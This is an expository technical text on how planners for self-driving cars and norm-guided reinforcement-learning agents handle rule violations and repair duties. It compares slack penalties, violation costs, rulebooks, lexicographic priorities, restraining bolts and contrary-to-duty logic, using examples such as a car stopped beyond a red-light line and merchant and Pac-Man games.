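
Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the controller as a prototype and list several limitations. It assumes that other road users keep a constant velocity, and its collision model represents the car as a single disc, which covers long vehicles poorly. Twelve of the 25 rules in the scoring program, including those on stop signs and pedestrian crossings, have no term of their own in the optimisation. Rules in the same tier use different units, so their slacks are not comparable. The simulation gave the controller perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and the timings were measured on a workstation rather than a car's computer.

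### The car beyond the stop line

Soft constraints avoid the choice between full and weak compliance. A car approaching a red light can keep its excess at zero, and will if the weight is high enough. The constraint still ranks the options of a car already beyond the line, and Rule P remains in force for both cars.

The weight must be large enough to keep the car stopped through the longest wait. Suppose each second of delay adds a penalty of 1 and driving through the junction produces a total excess of 21 metres. With a weight of 1, the car runs the light to avoid a 30-second wait, because 21 is less than 30. With a weight of 2, the penalty for running the light rises to 42, so the car waits 30 seconds but would still run the light to avoid a 60-second wait.

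For the stranded car, the slack at each sample is how far the car is past the line while it is in the junction on red. The designer can sum the slacks, sum their squares or take the largest slack.

| Option | Sum | Sum of squares | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| Reverse | 4.5 | 11.25 | 3 |
| Go forward | 21 | 179 | 11 |

Reversing has the lowest sum and the lowest sum of squares, and its largest distance is the same as for staying put. All three measures favour undoing the breach, but Rule S requires the car to clear the junction forwards.

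If Rule Q is a hard constraint, the car can only stay or go forward. The sum then favours going forward, as Rule S requires, but the other two measures favour staying. Hajieghrary and colleagues switched from a linear to a quadratic penalty to help the solver. Making the same switch here would reverse the car's decision.

The sum gives the right answer only because of the numbers in the example. If the junction were 4 metres wider, the car would still be inside it at the fourth sample, 15 metres beyond the line. Going forward would then total 36, more than the total for staying, although a car stuck in a wide junction is no less of an obstacle. A shorter planning horizon can also change the answer. A planner that looks 3 seconds ahead counts only four samples, so staying totals 12 and going forward 21. The planner stays, makes the same comparison a second later, and keeps the car in the junction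 until the light turns green.

Making Rule Q soft does not solve the problem either. Reversing covers 3 metres, so going forward is preferred to reversing if the penalty for each metre in reverse is more than 5.5. In the wider junction, that penalty would have to exceed 10.5, and staying would still be preferred to going forward. The designer would be adjusting penalties for each junction to reproduce a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

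The traffic-light rule in the tiered controller uses speed instead of distance. Within 30 metres of the stopping point, it penalises any speed above 0.5 metres per second, more heavily the closer the car is to that point. This makes sense for an approaching car, but if the software keeps applying the same formula beyond the line, a car standing in the junction has a slack of zero, while one clearing it at 4 metres per second starts with a slack of about 3. The scoring program has a similar bias. It records a violation when a car moves faster than 1 metre per second within 15 metres of a red light, so it can penalise a car for leaving the junction promptly but not for blocking it.

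### Which rules suit a distance measure

Slack suits rules whose remedy is to change the quantity the rule limits. A speeding driver should slow down, and a car that is 6 metres from the vehicle ahead when the rule requires 10 should open the gap by 4 metres. In both cases, each step towards compliance lowers the penalty.

Summed slack also ranks some violations that true-or-false formulas and robustness scores could not. If two paths around a broken-down vehicle leave the lane by the same maximum distance, the one that returns sooner has the lower total. Similarly, a car caught beside a truck at a no-overtaking sign has a lower total if it finishes the pass quickly than if it drives next to the truck for another kilometre.

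Slack works poorly when the remedy for breaking a rule is a different kind of act from limiting the excess. Under Governatori's privacy act, a designer could use the number of illegally collected records as the slack. This would discourage further collection, but destroying the records unread would not lower that number, so the penalty would not lead the planner to destroy them. In the junction example, the remedy even increases the measured excess before ending it.

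A designer could instead measure the distance to the far side of the junction, so that every metre forward reduced the penalty. This would produce the behaviour Rule S requires, but only because the designer had already decided on the remedy and chosen a measure to match it.

### Which limits should stay hard

Limits on what the machine can physically do should stay hard. For a car, these include the maximum steering angle, braking force and engine power. The equations of motion and the measured starting position should stay hard too. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. A planner that could exceed the braking limit in exchange for a penalty might plan to brake at 12 metres per second squared and stop in 9.4 metres, and the real car would then run past the planned stopping point.

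The planner sets controls such as steering and braking and can always choose permitted values, so hard limits on controls alone do not usually leave it without a solution. However, a collision or a measurement error can put the car outside limits on its state, such as position or speed. Morari therefore describes limits on controls as usually hard and limits on states as rarely hard.

Morari's slides illustrate the difference with a small aircraft. When the controller accounted for the maximum angle of the elevator (the control surface on the tail) but not for how fast the elevator can move, the aircraft oscillated instead of settling at the desired altitude. Including both limits made the flight stable. A third limit, on the aircraft's pitch, was for passenger comfort, and a planner could reasonably exceed it in an emergency.

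Some limits that look physical also include a decision about how the car should behave. Hajieghrary and colleagues set a hard bound of 0 to 30 metres per second on the car's speed. Most cars can reverse, but the lower limit forbids it, so that limit acts as an unstated version of Rule Q. A designer should list such a bound among the rules and decide whether it should still apply after a violation.

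Hajieghrary and colleagues made collision avoidance a soft constraint, though it might seem the most obvious candidate for a hard one. A car that another driver has just cut off may already be closer than the required distance. Because the limit is soft, the planner can still compare ways of opening the gap, whereas a hard limit would leave it with no plan. However, a soft limit doesn't guarantee that the car will keep the required distance even when it could, especially if the penalty is quadratic.

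## Violation costs and priorities that choose the least bad plan

A violation cost is a number that a planner assigns to breaking a particular rule, counted either once per breach or for as long as the breach lasts. Unlike a slack variable, which measures how far a quantity exceeds its limit, a violation cost can apply to any breach, such as failing to sound the horn or hand over goods. The planner adds up the costs, or compares them in order of priority, and chooses the least bad plan. For the car beyond the stop line, this can produce the forward exit that Rule S requires, depending on how the designer counts each violation and ranks the rules.

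### Keeping as many rules as possible

An early form of minimum-violation planning treats each rule as either kept or broken. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), Tumova and colleagues gave each formula of linear temporal logic a reward. Their planner looks for the path whose satisfied formulas have the highest total reward. If no path satisfies every formula, this path is the least-violating one. The algorithm constructs a single strategy, which takes much less computation than trying every subset of the formulas, since even ten formulas have 1,024 subsets.

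As with a separate automaton for each rule, Rule Q still counts against reversing after the car in the junction has broken Rule P. But the method cannot choose between staying in the junction and going forward.

### Charging once or by the second

Losing a reward has the same effect as paying a charge. Suppose breaking Rule P costs 1 and reversing costs q. The designer can charge for Rule P once, or for every second that the car is beyond the line on red. With one sample per second, the totals are as follows:

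| Option | Once-only charge | Charge per second |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 |
| Go forward | 1 | 3 |
| Reverse | 1 + q | 2 + q |

If a violation is penalized only once, staying and going forward incur the same penalty, so a planner that also penalizes acceleration leaves the car where it is.

The penalty per second breaks the tie in favour of going forward, which ends the violation after three samples. Reversing ends it after two, so the car goes forward only if q is more than 1 and reverses if q is smaller.

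Counting seconds is less sensitive to the size of the junction than adding up distances. In a junction 4 metres wider, going forward has a violation cost of 4, still far less than the 10 for staying, whereas staying had the lower summed distance. However, q must now be more than 2 to prevent reversing. The planner must also look far enough ahead to see the violation end. If it looks only two seconds ahead, it counts three samples, and staying and going forward tie again at 3.

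### Rulebooks

A designer who does not want to choose a value for q can rank the rules instead. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. A rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for compliance and higher scores for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of all road users, not only the car's. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities among them.

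Censi and colleagues write that they "use no concept of infeasibility". Even if every possible outcome is catastrophic, the car has to choose one, so the rulebook must compare them. They therefore advise against a speed-limit rule that returns 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. They suggest measuring how long the car exceeds the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For an unavoidable collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the human body, so that the car still brakes as hard as it can.

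Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. When all the rules form a single ranking, this gives lexicographic priority. The planner compares two outcomes on the highest rule and moves to the next only if they tie, so no gain on a lower rule can outweigh a loss on a higher one.

For the car in the junction, let Rule P count seconds and let Rule Q record whether the car reverses. The ranking determines the result:

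| Priority | Order of the options, best first |
|---|---|
| P above Q | reverse, go forward, stay |
| Q above P | go forward, stay, reverse |
| P and Q unranked | go forward is better than stay; reverse is not comparable with either |

Ranking Rule Q above Rule P gives the answer Rule S requires, without needing a value for q. If saving time ranks below both rules, a car still approaching the red light stops, because stopping breaks neither rule. One specification therefore handles both cars correctly, which neither the full nor the weak compliance formula could. But under the same ranking, a car in a dead-end street too narrow to turn round in would never leave, because progress ranks below Rule Q.

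A rulebook may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi and colleagues let developers complete it later by ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one, or adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes reverses a preference the rulebook already contains, so an international rulebook could serve as the basis for national ones. Adding a rule higher up is riskier because it can overturn existing preferences. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a later version of the method sorts all rules into ranked classes, so that every pair is comparable.

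An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how much can depend on the ranking. While a test car was driving at 9.5 metres per second, they simulated the sudden appearance of two vehicles about 12 metres away, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

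When its only rule measured the expected speed at impact, the planner swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path left more room to brake. Censi and colleagues then gave avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. The planner now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against traffic, which made the impact faster but kept the car from being at fault. Both rulebooks gave the planner a definite answer, but they can't both be right. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave such priorities to national regulation based on public debate.

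### A lexicographic planner for signal temporal logic

Lexicographic priorities are easy to state but slow to compute. The usual method solves one optimisation problem per rule, starting with the most important, and turns each result into a constraint on the next problem. Halder and colleagues instead combine all the violations into one number, so the planner solves only one problem.

The violations of each rule are first sorted into levels. Level 0 means the path complies, and higher levels mean worse violations. Without levels, a tiny difference in cost on a higher-priority rule would make the lower-priority rules irrelevant. For example, a path with costs of 3.005 on the higher-priority rule and 100 on the lower one would beat a path with costs of 3.006 and 2.

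The planner then writes the levels next to each other as binary digits, with the most important rule first. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane. The collision rule has one level of violation, progress has six and the lane rule has three, so they need one, three and two binary digits. The total is therefore 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

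| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes equally far out but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Makes the most progress but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The worst possible violations of the two lower rules add up to 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. The same holds at every rank, so the path with the lowest total is also the best in lexicographic order.

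Using levels can give a different result from using exact costs. The third path makes slightly more progress than the second, but both are at level 1 for progress, so the lane rule decides between them. Halder and colleagues measured this effect on 10,000 random problems with eight rules each. The more levels they used, the closer the results came to the exact lexicographic optimum.

Standard robustness scores measure either the size of a violation or its duration, so Halder and colleagues designed a score that combines them. At each moment of an ongoing violation, they add the size of the violation to w times the share of the planning period that has passed. The score is the largest of these sums, and lower is better. For the car in the junction, staying scores 3 + w and going forward scores 11 + 2w/9. With w = 15, the value used in their driving tests, staying scores 18 and going forward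 about 14.3, so going forward is better. With w = 10, staying scores 13 and going forward about 13.2, so staying is better. Ranking the rules removes the need for weights between them, but the score for each rule still depends on w.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark, with 12 ranked rules. The planner took 0.38 seconds per plan on average. The usual method took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a solution in 51.3% of scenarios. Where both methods succeeded, their solutions were nearly identical in quality.

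The failures are due more to the search than to the usual method itself. Each problem in the sequence has at least one solution, the path found for the previous rule. But the researchers' solver tries random variations of the controls and discards any that miss an earlier result, so it can easily fail to find that path. The speed advantage is clearer, but the planner is still too slow for real-time use at the tested settings, because it works in steps of 0.2 seconds and would not finish one plan before the next was due.

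In one simulated drive, an ambulance approached from behind and the car moved out of its lane to let it pass, because making way ranked above staying in the lane. The car then returned to its lane, and later braked hard when another driver cut in. When the researchers replaced their measure of violation with one based only on duration, the car drove off the road and did not come back. Paths that don't get fully back into the lane within the 3-second planning period can all have the same duration of violation, even if some come much closer to returning.

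Halder and colleagues would use this planner only after an ordinary planner has failed to find a lawful path and an attempt to repair its plan has also failed. A safety operator or an automated check should then approve the planned violation. Without approval, the car defaults to a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Anderson's reduction and normative restraining bolts

Reducing an existing violation isn't always the right remedy. The merchant among the bandits, for example, should hand over its goods, which is a separate duty and needs a cost of its own. The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed a suitable way of thinking about duties in 1958. On Anderson's account, "p is obligatory" means that a sanction necessarily follows if p is false. In symbols:

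O(p) = necessarily (not p implies sanction)

A world in which p is false and the sanction applies is perfectly consistent. The formula therefore allows for violations, unlike "necessarily p".

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, turned this idea into a training method. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey. Their normative restraining bolt works as follows:

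1. The designer writes a formula for the violation of each norm. For "p is obligatory when q", it is F(q and not p), which is true if q is true and p is false at some moment.
2. Software translates each formula into an automaton that reaches a final state when the agent violates the norm.
3. The agent observes the state of every automaton along with the state of its environment.
4. Whenever an automaton reaches its final state, the agent loses the penalty for that norm. Its reward for the step is its ordinary reward minus all such penalties.

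The formulas can refer to actions as well as states, so a designer can write "does not unload" directly instead of describing unloading by its effects. A permission returns the points deducted for a violation. In one version of the merchant game, a merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood but gets them back if it carries no wood.

An earlier version of the restraining bolt rewarded agents for satisfying formulas. This works badly for conditional duties. An agent complies with "if there is a tree, do not cut it" whenever there is no tree, so it can collect rewards by wasting time.

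Neufeld and colleagues work through an example in which a merchant earns r points for every step on which it does not cut wood. To make the merchant give up the profit from the wood, r must be more than 103.1. But the merchant can also collect r at each step by staying in a dangerous area, trying in vain to escape. To make it leave, r must be less than 60.0. No value of r meets both conditions. A penalty for cutting wood avoids the conflict, because the merchant then gains nothing by staying.

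### Resetting the automaton after each breach

The final state of each automaton is a sink state, so without a reset, the automaton would stay there after one violation and the agent would keep incurring the violation cost whatever it did next. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation, in a way that depends on the kind of duty.

For an obligation that applies at a single moment, or one to achieve something before a deadline, the automaton returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation. The obligation is still in force, so the agent incurs the penalty again if the violation continues.

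In the 2024 merchant run, the merchant was penalised 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload its goods during an attack. The researchers set up the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, which forced it through the first dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, it unloaded its goods there and then avoided the second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more resources. Neither the full nor the weak compliance formula could produce this behaviour.

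Neufeld and colleagues report that without resets, the merchant would not have avoided the second area. After the first violation it would have incurred the penalty either way, so the penalty could no longer influence its choice. The run covers a single map with penalties found by trial and error, so it shows that the method can produce the right behaviour, but not how reliably.

### A separate charge for the later duty

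The same approach simplifies the junction example. Suppose breaking Rule P costs 1, reversing costs q and breaking Rule S costs s, with each cost counted only once. Staying then costs 1 + s, reversing costs 1 + s + q and going forward costs 1. Going forward has the lowest cost for any positive s, whatever the value of q and the width of the junction. All three options include the cost of breaking Rule P, but going forward avoids the cost of breaking Rule S.

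Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* that, with any positive weights, violating both a primary obligation and its contrary-to-duty obligation incurs a larger total penalty than violating the primary obligation alone. They add that a designer must choose the weights more carefully when several norms interact. The agent's own goals can also interfere. The car loses almost nothing by going forward, but the merchant loses its goods by unloading them, so the penalty has to outweigh that loss.

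### Computing the penalties

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced trial and error in setting penalties with an algorithm. The designer ranks the norms, and the algorithm finds the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking.

The algorithm treats each norm as a separate objective. It first computes every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties. It then selects the one with the fewest violations of the highest-ranked norm, breaking ties by the next norm, and so on. Violations that happen later count for less. Finally, it solves a linear program to find the smallest penalties that give the selected policy a higher total value than any of the others. Neufeld and colleagues prove that an agent respects the ranking if it learns an optimal policy under these penalties.

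For the merchant's two duties, the algorithm returned penalties of 2.9 for being in a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to unload. Both are a little over half the hand-chosen values of 5 and 120, and they lead to the same behaviour. The researchers describe this calculation as fairly trivial.

A case with conflicting norms needed far more computation. The merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. Finding the two penalties took about two and a half hours on one processor core and just under 256 gigabytes of memory. The number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of states, and every additional norm adds states. The method therefore suits small environments, although the penalties only need to be calculated once, before training.

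### Pac-Man with a duty after eating a ghost

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined restraining bolts with deep learning, which can handle many more states. They used a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man with two ghosts. The player earns 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for eating a ghost that is temporarily harmless and 500 for winning. It loses 1 point per step. The most demanding set of norms contained three duties:

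- Do not eat ghosts.
- Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- After eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

The duty to eat a ghost early takes priority over the ban on eating ghosts, so an ideal player eats exactly one per game. The duty to stop is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-networks (DQN), and compared them with agents trained without norms. The table shows per-game averages for 20 trained agents, each tested on 10,000 games.

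| Measure | PPO, no norms | PPO, norms | DQN, no norms | DQN, norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghost eaten in time | 0.727 | 0.033 | 0.647 | 0.119 |
| Ghosts eaten | 3.644 | 1.099 | 3.712 | 0.860 |
| Did not stop after eating | 3.388 | 0.003 | 3.433 | 0.000 |
| Games won | 85.2% | 90.0% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| Score | 1,498 | 1,030 | 1,490 | 856 |

The PPO agents came close to the ideal. They ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to stop after eating one about three times per thousand ghosts. Their score fell by about 470 points, roughly the loss expected from eating 2.5 fewer ghosts. The DQN agents always stopped after eating a ghost, but they more often failed to eat one in time and won fewer games than they did without norms.

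This is stronger evidence than the single merchant run, because it covers many agents and games. However, the player loses very little by stopping for one turn, while the merchant loses a lot by handing over all its goods. The agents also received a ready-made description of the game, including the positions of the ghosts. When Neufeld and colleagues trained agents from screen images instead, they got good results for simpler norms but not for this set. The penalty for failing to eat a ghost arrives late, and the agents had trouble connecting it with their earlier choices.

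### When a cost becomes a price

A prohibition with a penalty can work like a fee, because an agent that maximises its total reward breaks the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. The merchant's penalty of 5 would not stop it from entering the second dangerous area if the goods it could keep were valuable enough.

The Pac-Man experiments show this effect and its limits. When the only norm was the ban on eating ghosts, the researchers tried penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. Higher penalties led to fewer violations and lower scores, until both levelled off with almost no violations left. Beyond that level, the agents no longer broke the rule for profit. The search settled on a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the value of a ghost.

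A high enough penalty can therefore stop an agent from breaking rules for gain in the environment where it trained, but not if the agent later meets a much larger reward for breaking them. Lexicographic priority is more robust, since no amount of time saved can justify running a red light if saving time ranks below obeying the light. For some compensatory obligations, the law may intend to set a price. A customer who pays an invoice late with the required interest has arguably done enough. The objection matters most for sub-ideal obligations such as Rule S.

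### Weights that depend on units and rewards

A penalty is meaningful only relative to the rewards it competes with. If the merchant's goods doubled in value, the smallest sufficient penalties would roughly double too, although the norms would be no more important. Nor do the penalties reliably rank the norms by priority. In the 2025 calculation for the conflicting norms, the duty to reach the market before sunset had the higher priority but received a penalty of only 15.5, compared with 57.5 for being in a dangerous area, probably because the merchant already earned rewards for selling at the market.

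Weights can also decide what an agent does when it is uncertain. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe a car that should move right for an emergency vehicle but must not do so if a cyclist is there. The car cannot tell whether one is there, so it assumes the worst case for each option. With weights of 1 for making way and 2 for protecting the cyclist, it stays put. With the weights swapped, it would move right. The stranded car faces a similar choice if it cannot see whether the way ahead is free.

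Designers can reduce these problems by stating a ranking and letting an algorithm derive the weights. People can then read the priorities and check them without access to the reward function. But the weights apply only to the environment and rewards used to calculate them, so a designer has to recalculate them when either changes.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict priority has its own drawback. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) imagine a self-driving car whose highest rule is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of collision, while staying in the garage carries none. Under a strict lexicographic order, even a tiny difference in risk outweighs all lower priorities, so the car never leaves the garage.

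Halder and colleagues' levels do not solve this problem, because their level 0 includes only costs of exactly zero. A designer could extend level 0 to cover some risk, but would then have to decide how much to accept.

Neufeld and colleagues weaken the order instead. They rate each trained agent by its score as a share of the maximum, plus a compliance rating for each norm. The compliance rating is 1 if the agent never violates the norm and 0 if it violates it as often as possible. They multiply each compliance rating by b raised to the norm's rank. The designer chooses the number b, and more important norms have higher ranks.

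Suppose avoiding collisions is the only norm and has rank 1. A car that stays in the garage gets 0 for its journey and a compliance rating of 1. A car that completes its journey gets 1 for it and a compliance rating of 0.999. With b = 10, the totals are 10 and 10.99, so the car drives. With b = 10,000, they are 10,000 and 9,991, so the car stays in the garage. The larger b is, the closer the result comes to a strict order.

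In the Pac-Man experiments, the researchers used b = 10 and searched for penalties that produced highly rated agents. They also tested other values of b under norms that allowed the player to eat one of the two ghosts. At higher values of b, agents complied slightly better with the higher-priority duty to eat a ghost in time but violated the lower-priority ban on eating the other ghost many more times, so a weaker priority order gave better results overall.

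For each set of norms, the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties and trained five agents on each combination. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search at that length takes about 2,500 core-hours per set of norms.

Weakening the order also brings back the exchange rates between norms that strict priority was meant to remove. With b = 10, a gain of 10 percentage points in compliance with one norm offsets a loss of 1 point on the norm ranked just above it. This may be acceptable for ghosts in a game, but a designer who trades collisions against late arrivals would have to defend the rate openly. A search over penalties cannot justify it.

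## Explicit rules for what to do after a violation

Penalties and rankings lead a planner to the right response only indirectly. A designer who knows what the machine should do after breaking a rule can instead write that duty as a reparational rule, such as Rule S, which requires the stranded car to clear the junction forwards. Unlike a penalty, this rule applies regardless of what the car gains or loses by obeying it. But the machine has to detect that it has broken the first rule, and the repair can also fail.

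### What a reparational rule has to specify

Rule S does not specify how soon the car must leave the junction or what it should do if it cannot. The table adds a deadline and a last resort, both invented.

| | Clearing the junction | Warning others |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The car is beyond the line on red and the way is free | The car has missed the deadline for clearing, or the way is blocked |
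| Act | Drive forwards out of the junction | Stay still, switch on the hazard lights and sound the horn |
| Deadline | Be out within 5 seconds | Start at once and continue while the trigger applies and the light is red |
| Primary obligation | Rule P stays in force | Rule P stays in force |
| If the repair fails | Warn others | No further rule |

The duty to clear the junction is an achievement obligation, so it needs a deadline. Without one, a car could stay in the junction indefinitely without breaking this duty, and the duty to warn others would never take effect.

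Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo work out such timings in an article in Robaldo and van der Torre's *Reasoning for Legal AI* (2019), a special issue of a logic journal. They give each duty a type and a period in which it applies. Besides achievement and maintenance obligations, they include punctual obligations, which apply at a single instant. For example, new bank customers have a maintenance obligation to keep a positive balance for 30 days. If they fail, the bank has a punctual obligation to block the account immediately.

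The designer also has to decide whether the primary obligation still applies after it is violated. In another of their examples, a debt is due by tomorrow, and a late payer also owes a fine within three days. Paying only the fine is not enough, because the debt remains. Rule P similarly persists after a violation.

### The operator ⊗

The operator ⊗, which Governatori used for the privacy act, comes from earlier work on repairs. Governatori and Rotolo's *A Gentzen System for Reasoning with Contrary-To-Duty Obligations* uses it to join a primary obligation and its repair in a single norm. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory and that, if the agent violates a, b becomes obligatory as the repair. A chain can be longer, as in a ⊗ b ⊗ c.

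The main inference rule, in its simplest form, is:

from "Γ ⇒ a" and "Δ, not a ⇒ b", infer "Γ, Δ ⇒ a ⊗ b"

Γ and Δ stand for lists of conditions, and the arrow means that these conditions make what follows it obligatory. If one norm requires a, and another requires b when a has failed, the second norm is a repair for the first. A norm that applies only when both a and b have failed adds a third link in the same way.

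For the junction, let "clear" stand for driving forwards out of the junction before the deadline and "warn" for staying still and warning others.

| Line | Norm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, free ⇒ not beyond | Rule P, when the way is free |
| 2 | red, free, beyond ⇒ clear | Rule S |
| 3 | red, free ⇒ not beyond ⊗ clear | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | red, free, beyond, not clear ⇒ warn | the last resort |
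| 5 | red, free ⇒ not beyond ⊗ clear ⊗ warn | lines 3 and 4 |

Rule P also applies when the way is blocked, and a similar derivation then gives "red, blocked ⇒ not beyond ⊗ warn". The designer should replace the original Rule P with these two chains. If the plain norm "red ⇒ not beyond" stayed in the system beside them, it would have no repair, and a car that cleared the junction perfectly would still count as having an unrepaired violation.

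Longer chains also handle the late-paying customer, who was not compliant under the earlier definition of weak compliance. In the 2019 article, this customer is legally compliant because the final payment, with 10 per cent interest, repairs both earlier failures.

### Why a repair is not an alternative

An ordinary "or" doesn't rank its two parts, whichever is written first. The formula "not beyond or clear" therefore treats a car that stops at the line and a car that drives straight through the red light as equally good.

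The order of the formulas in a ⊗ expression matters. "Clear ⊗ not beyond" would make driving through the junction every car's first duty at a red light, and stopping at the line the repair. Governatori and Rotolo explain a ⊗ b informally as "a, or if not a, then b". In classical logic this is equivalent to "a or b", so they use a weaker logic in which the order counts.

They then classify situations by the first link in the chain that the agent meets, if any. A situation is ideal with respect to a norm if the agent meets the first link, sub-ideal if the agent violates the first link but meets a later one, and non-ideal if the agent violates every link.

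Sometimes a rule-maker wants to offer a choice between repairs. In one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, John eats a piece of a cake meant for guests, and his mother tells him to buy another cake or apologise. Two chains can express this choice. Both start with the primary obligation, but one then puts buying before apologising and the other puts apologising first.

### Solving the junction example

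The table applies the chain from line 5 to the car standing 3 metres beyond the line with the way free.

| Option | Not beyond | Clear | Warn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward | violated | met | not needed | sub-ideal |
| Stay and warn others | violated | violated | met | sub-ideal |
| Stay without a warning | violated | violated | violated | non-ideal |
| Reverse | violated | violated | violated | non-ideal |

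Going forward gets the car out of the junction after 3 seconds, within the 5-second deadline. Reversing fails the third link because the car does not stay still, and it also breaks Rule Q.

Under the original definitions, the agent ought to do whatever makes the situation at least sub-ideal. The first two options both do this, so the definitions give no basis for choosing between them. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding degrees of violation but leave this to future work.

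A later version of the logic settles which duty applies. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo present it in a paper in Liu, Marra and colleagues' conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021). A link comes into force only after the logic has derived that every earlier link was obligatory and that the agent violated each one. The car has violated Rule P, so the duty to clear the junction is in force and the car should go forward. The duty to warn is not yet in force, because the car has not failed to clear the junction.

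The designer did not have to set any penalties to get this answer. A much wider junction would need a longer deadline, but the duty would stay the same.

While a car is still approaching the line, only the first link is in force, and it requires the car to stop. A planner must not accept every plan that is at least sub-ideal, because that test, like weak compliance, would let the car drive straight through. The planner should always meet the earliest link it still can.

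### Being bound to keep a promise and to apologise

While the car is clearing the junction, Rules P and S are both in force. Many deontic logics let us combine any two obligations into one, so in those logics the car ought both to be behind the line and to drive forwards out of the junction.

This is the same pragmatic oddity as in the broken promise example. In practice, a planner that looks for a plan meeting every current duty will find none, so adding a reparational rule would not remove the infeasibility it was meant to fix.

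Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo accept that both duties are in force, but think it odd to join them into a single duty that nobody can fulfil. The simplest fix is never to join duties, but this also blocks harmless conclusions, such as that a driver who ought to stop and ought to switch on the hazard lights ought to do both. The three researchers therefore follow a suggestion by the logicians Parent and van der Torre and join duties only if none of them depends on the violation of another.

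Their logic checks this by looking at the order of steps in a proof. It may join a and b if some proof derives the duty to do each without first establishing that the other has failed. Another test for dependence is to delete the violation from the facts, along with any rules that would derive it, and see whether the duty still follows. Without the fact that the car is beyond the line, the duty to clear no longer follows, so the logic does not join it to Rule P.

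The test also detects duties that depend indirectly on a violation. Suppose running a red light makes the car an obstruction, and any car that is an obstruction must switch on its hazard lights. The duty to switch them on depends on the violation, even though the hazard-light rule doesn't mention red lights. If a duty also has a source independent of the violation, the logic can still join it to the primary obligation. For example, someone who broke a promise and was also rude would owe an apology for the rudeness even if they had kept the promise, so "keep the promise and apologise" is a sensible duty in that case.

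The check takes a number of computing steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set, so it is practical for large rule sets. It prevents an impossible joint duty, but the planner still needs an instruction about which of the two duties to act on. If the planner acted on Rule P alone, it would have a reason to reverse.

### When the last link fails

Suppose the engine stalls and an electrical fault disables the horn and hazard lights. The car then violates all three links. Whatever it does next, its situation is non-ideal with respect to the chain, so the chain no longer distinguishes staying put from rolling into crossing traffic.

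The 2019 article marks the end of a chain with the symbol ⊥, which stands for something nobody can comply with. The link before ⊥ is the last chance to comply. A designer could add a fourth link, such as alerting a remote operator, but the radio can fail too. Any chain a designer writes is finite, so adding links can only delay the point where the rules give no guidance.

An exhausted chain can also hide differences in compliance with other rules. Governatori and Rotolo classify a whole situation as non-ideal if it is non-ideal with respect to even one norm. After the electrical fault, a car that then breaks the speed limit would get the same overall verdict as one that does not. A monitor should therefore report a separate verdict for each norm.

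Later rules in the chain are more useful if they depend on fewer working parts of the vehicle. Clearing the junction requires an engine, steering and a view of the road, while warning others requires only electrical power. Once the last rule has failed, the planner could still use violation costs or a ranking of rules to compare the remaining options.

### Duties after a collision

Traffic law contains a similar series of duties. Under section 34 of the German road traffic regulations, everyone involved in an accident must stop immediately, make the scene safe for other traffic and help anyone injured. If the damage is slight, they must also move aside without delay. They must give their details on request and stay at the scene until the others have been able to record what they need. If nobody is there to do so, they must wait for a reasonable time and leave their name and address. After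 leaving, they must still make it possible to establish the facts.

British law sets a firmer deadline. Section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 covers accidents that injure somebody else or damage certain property, including other vehicles. The driver must stop and, if anyone with reasonable grounds asks, give their own name and address, the owner's, and the vehicle's registration. A driver who does not give a name and address for any reason must report the accident to the police as soon as reasonably practicable, and in any case within 24 hours.

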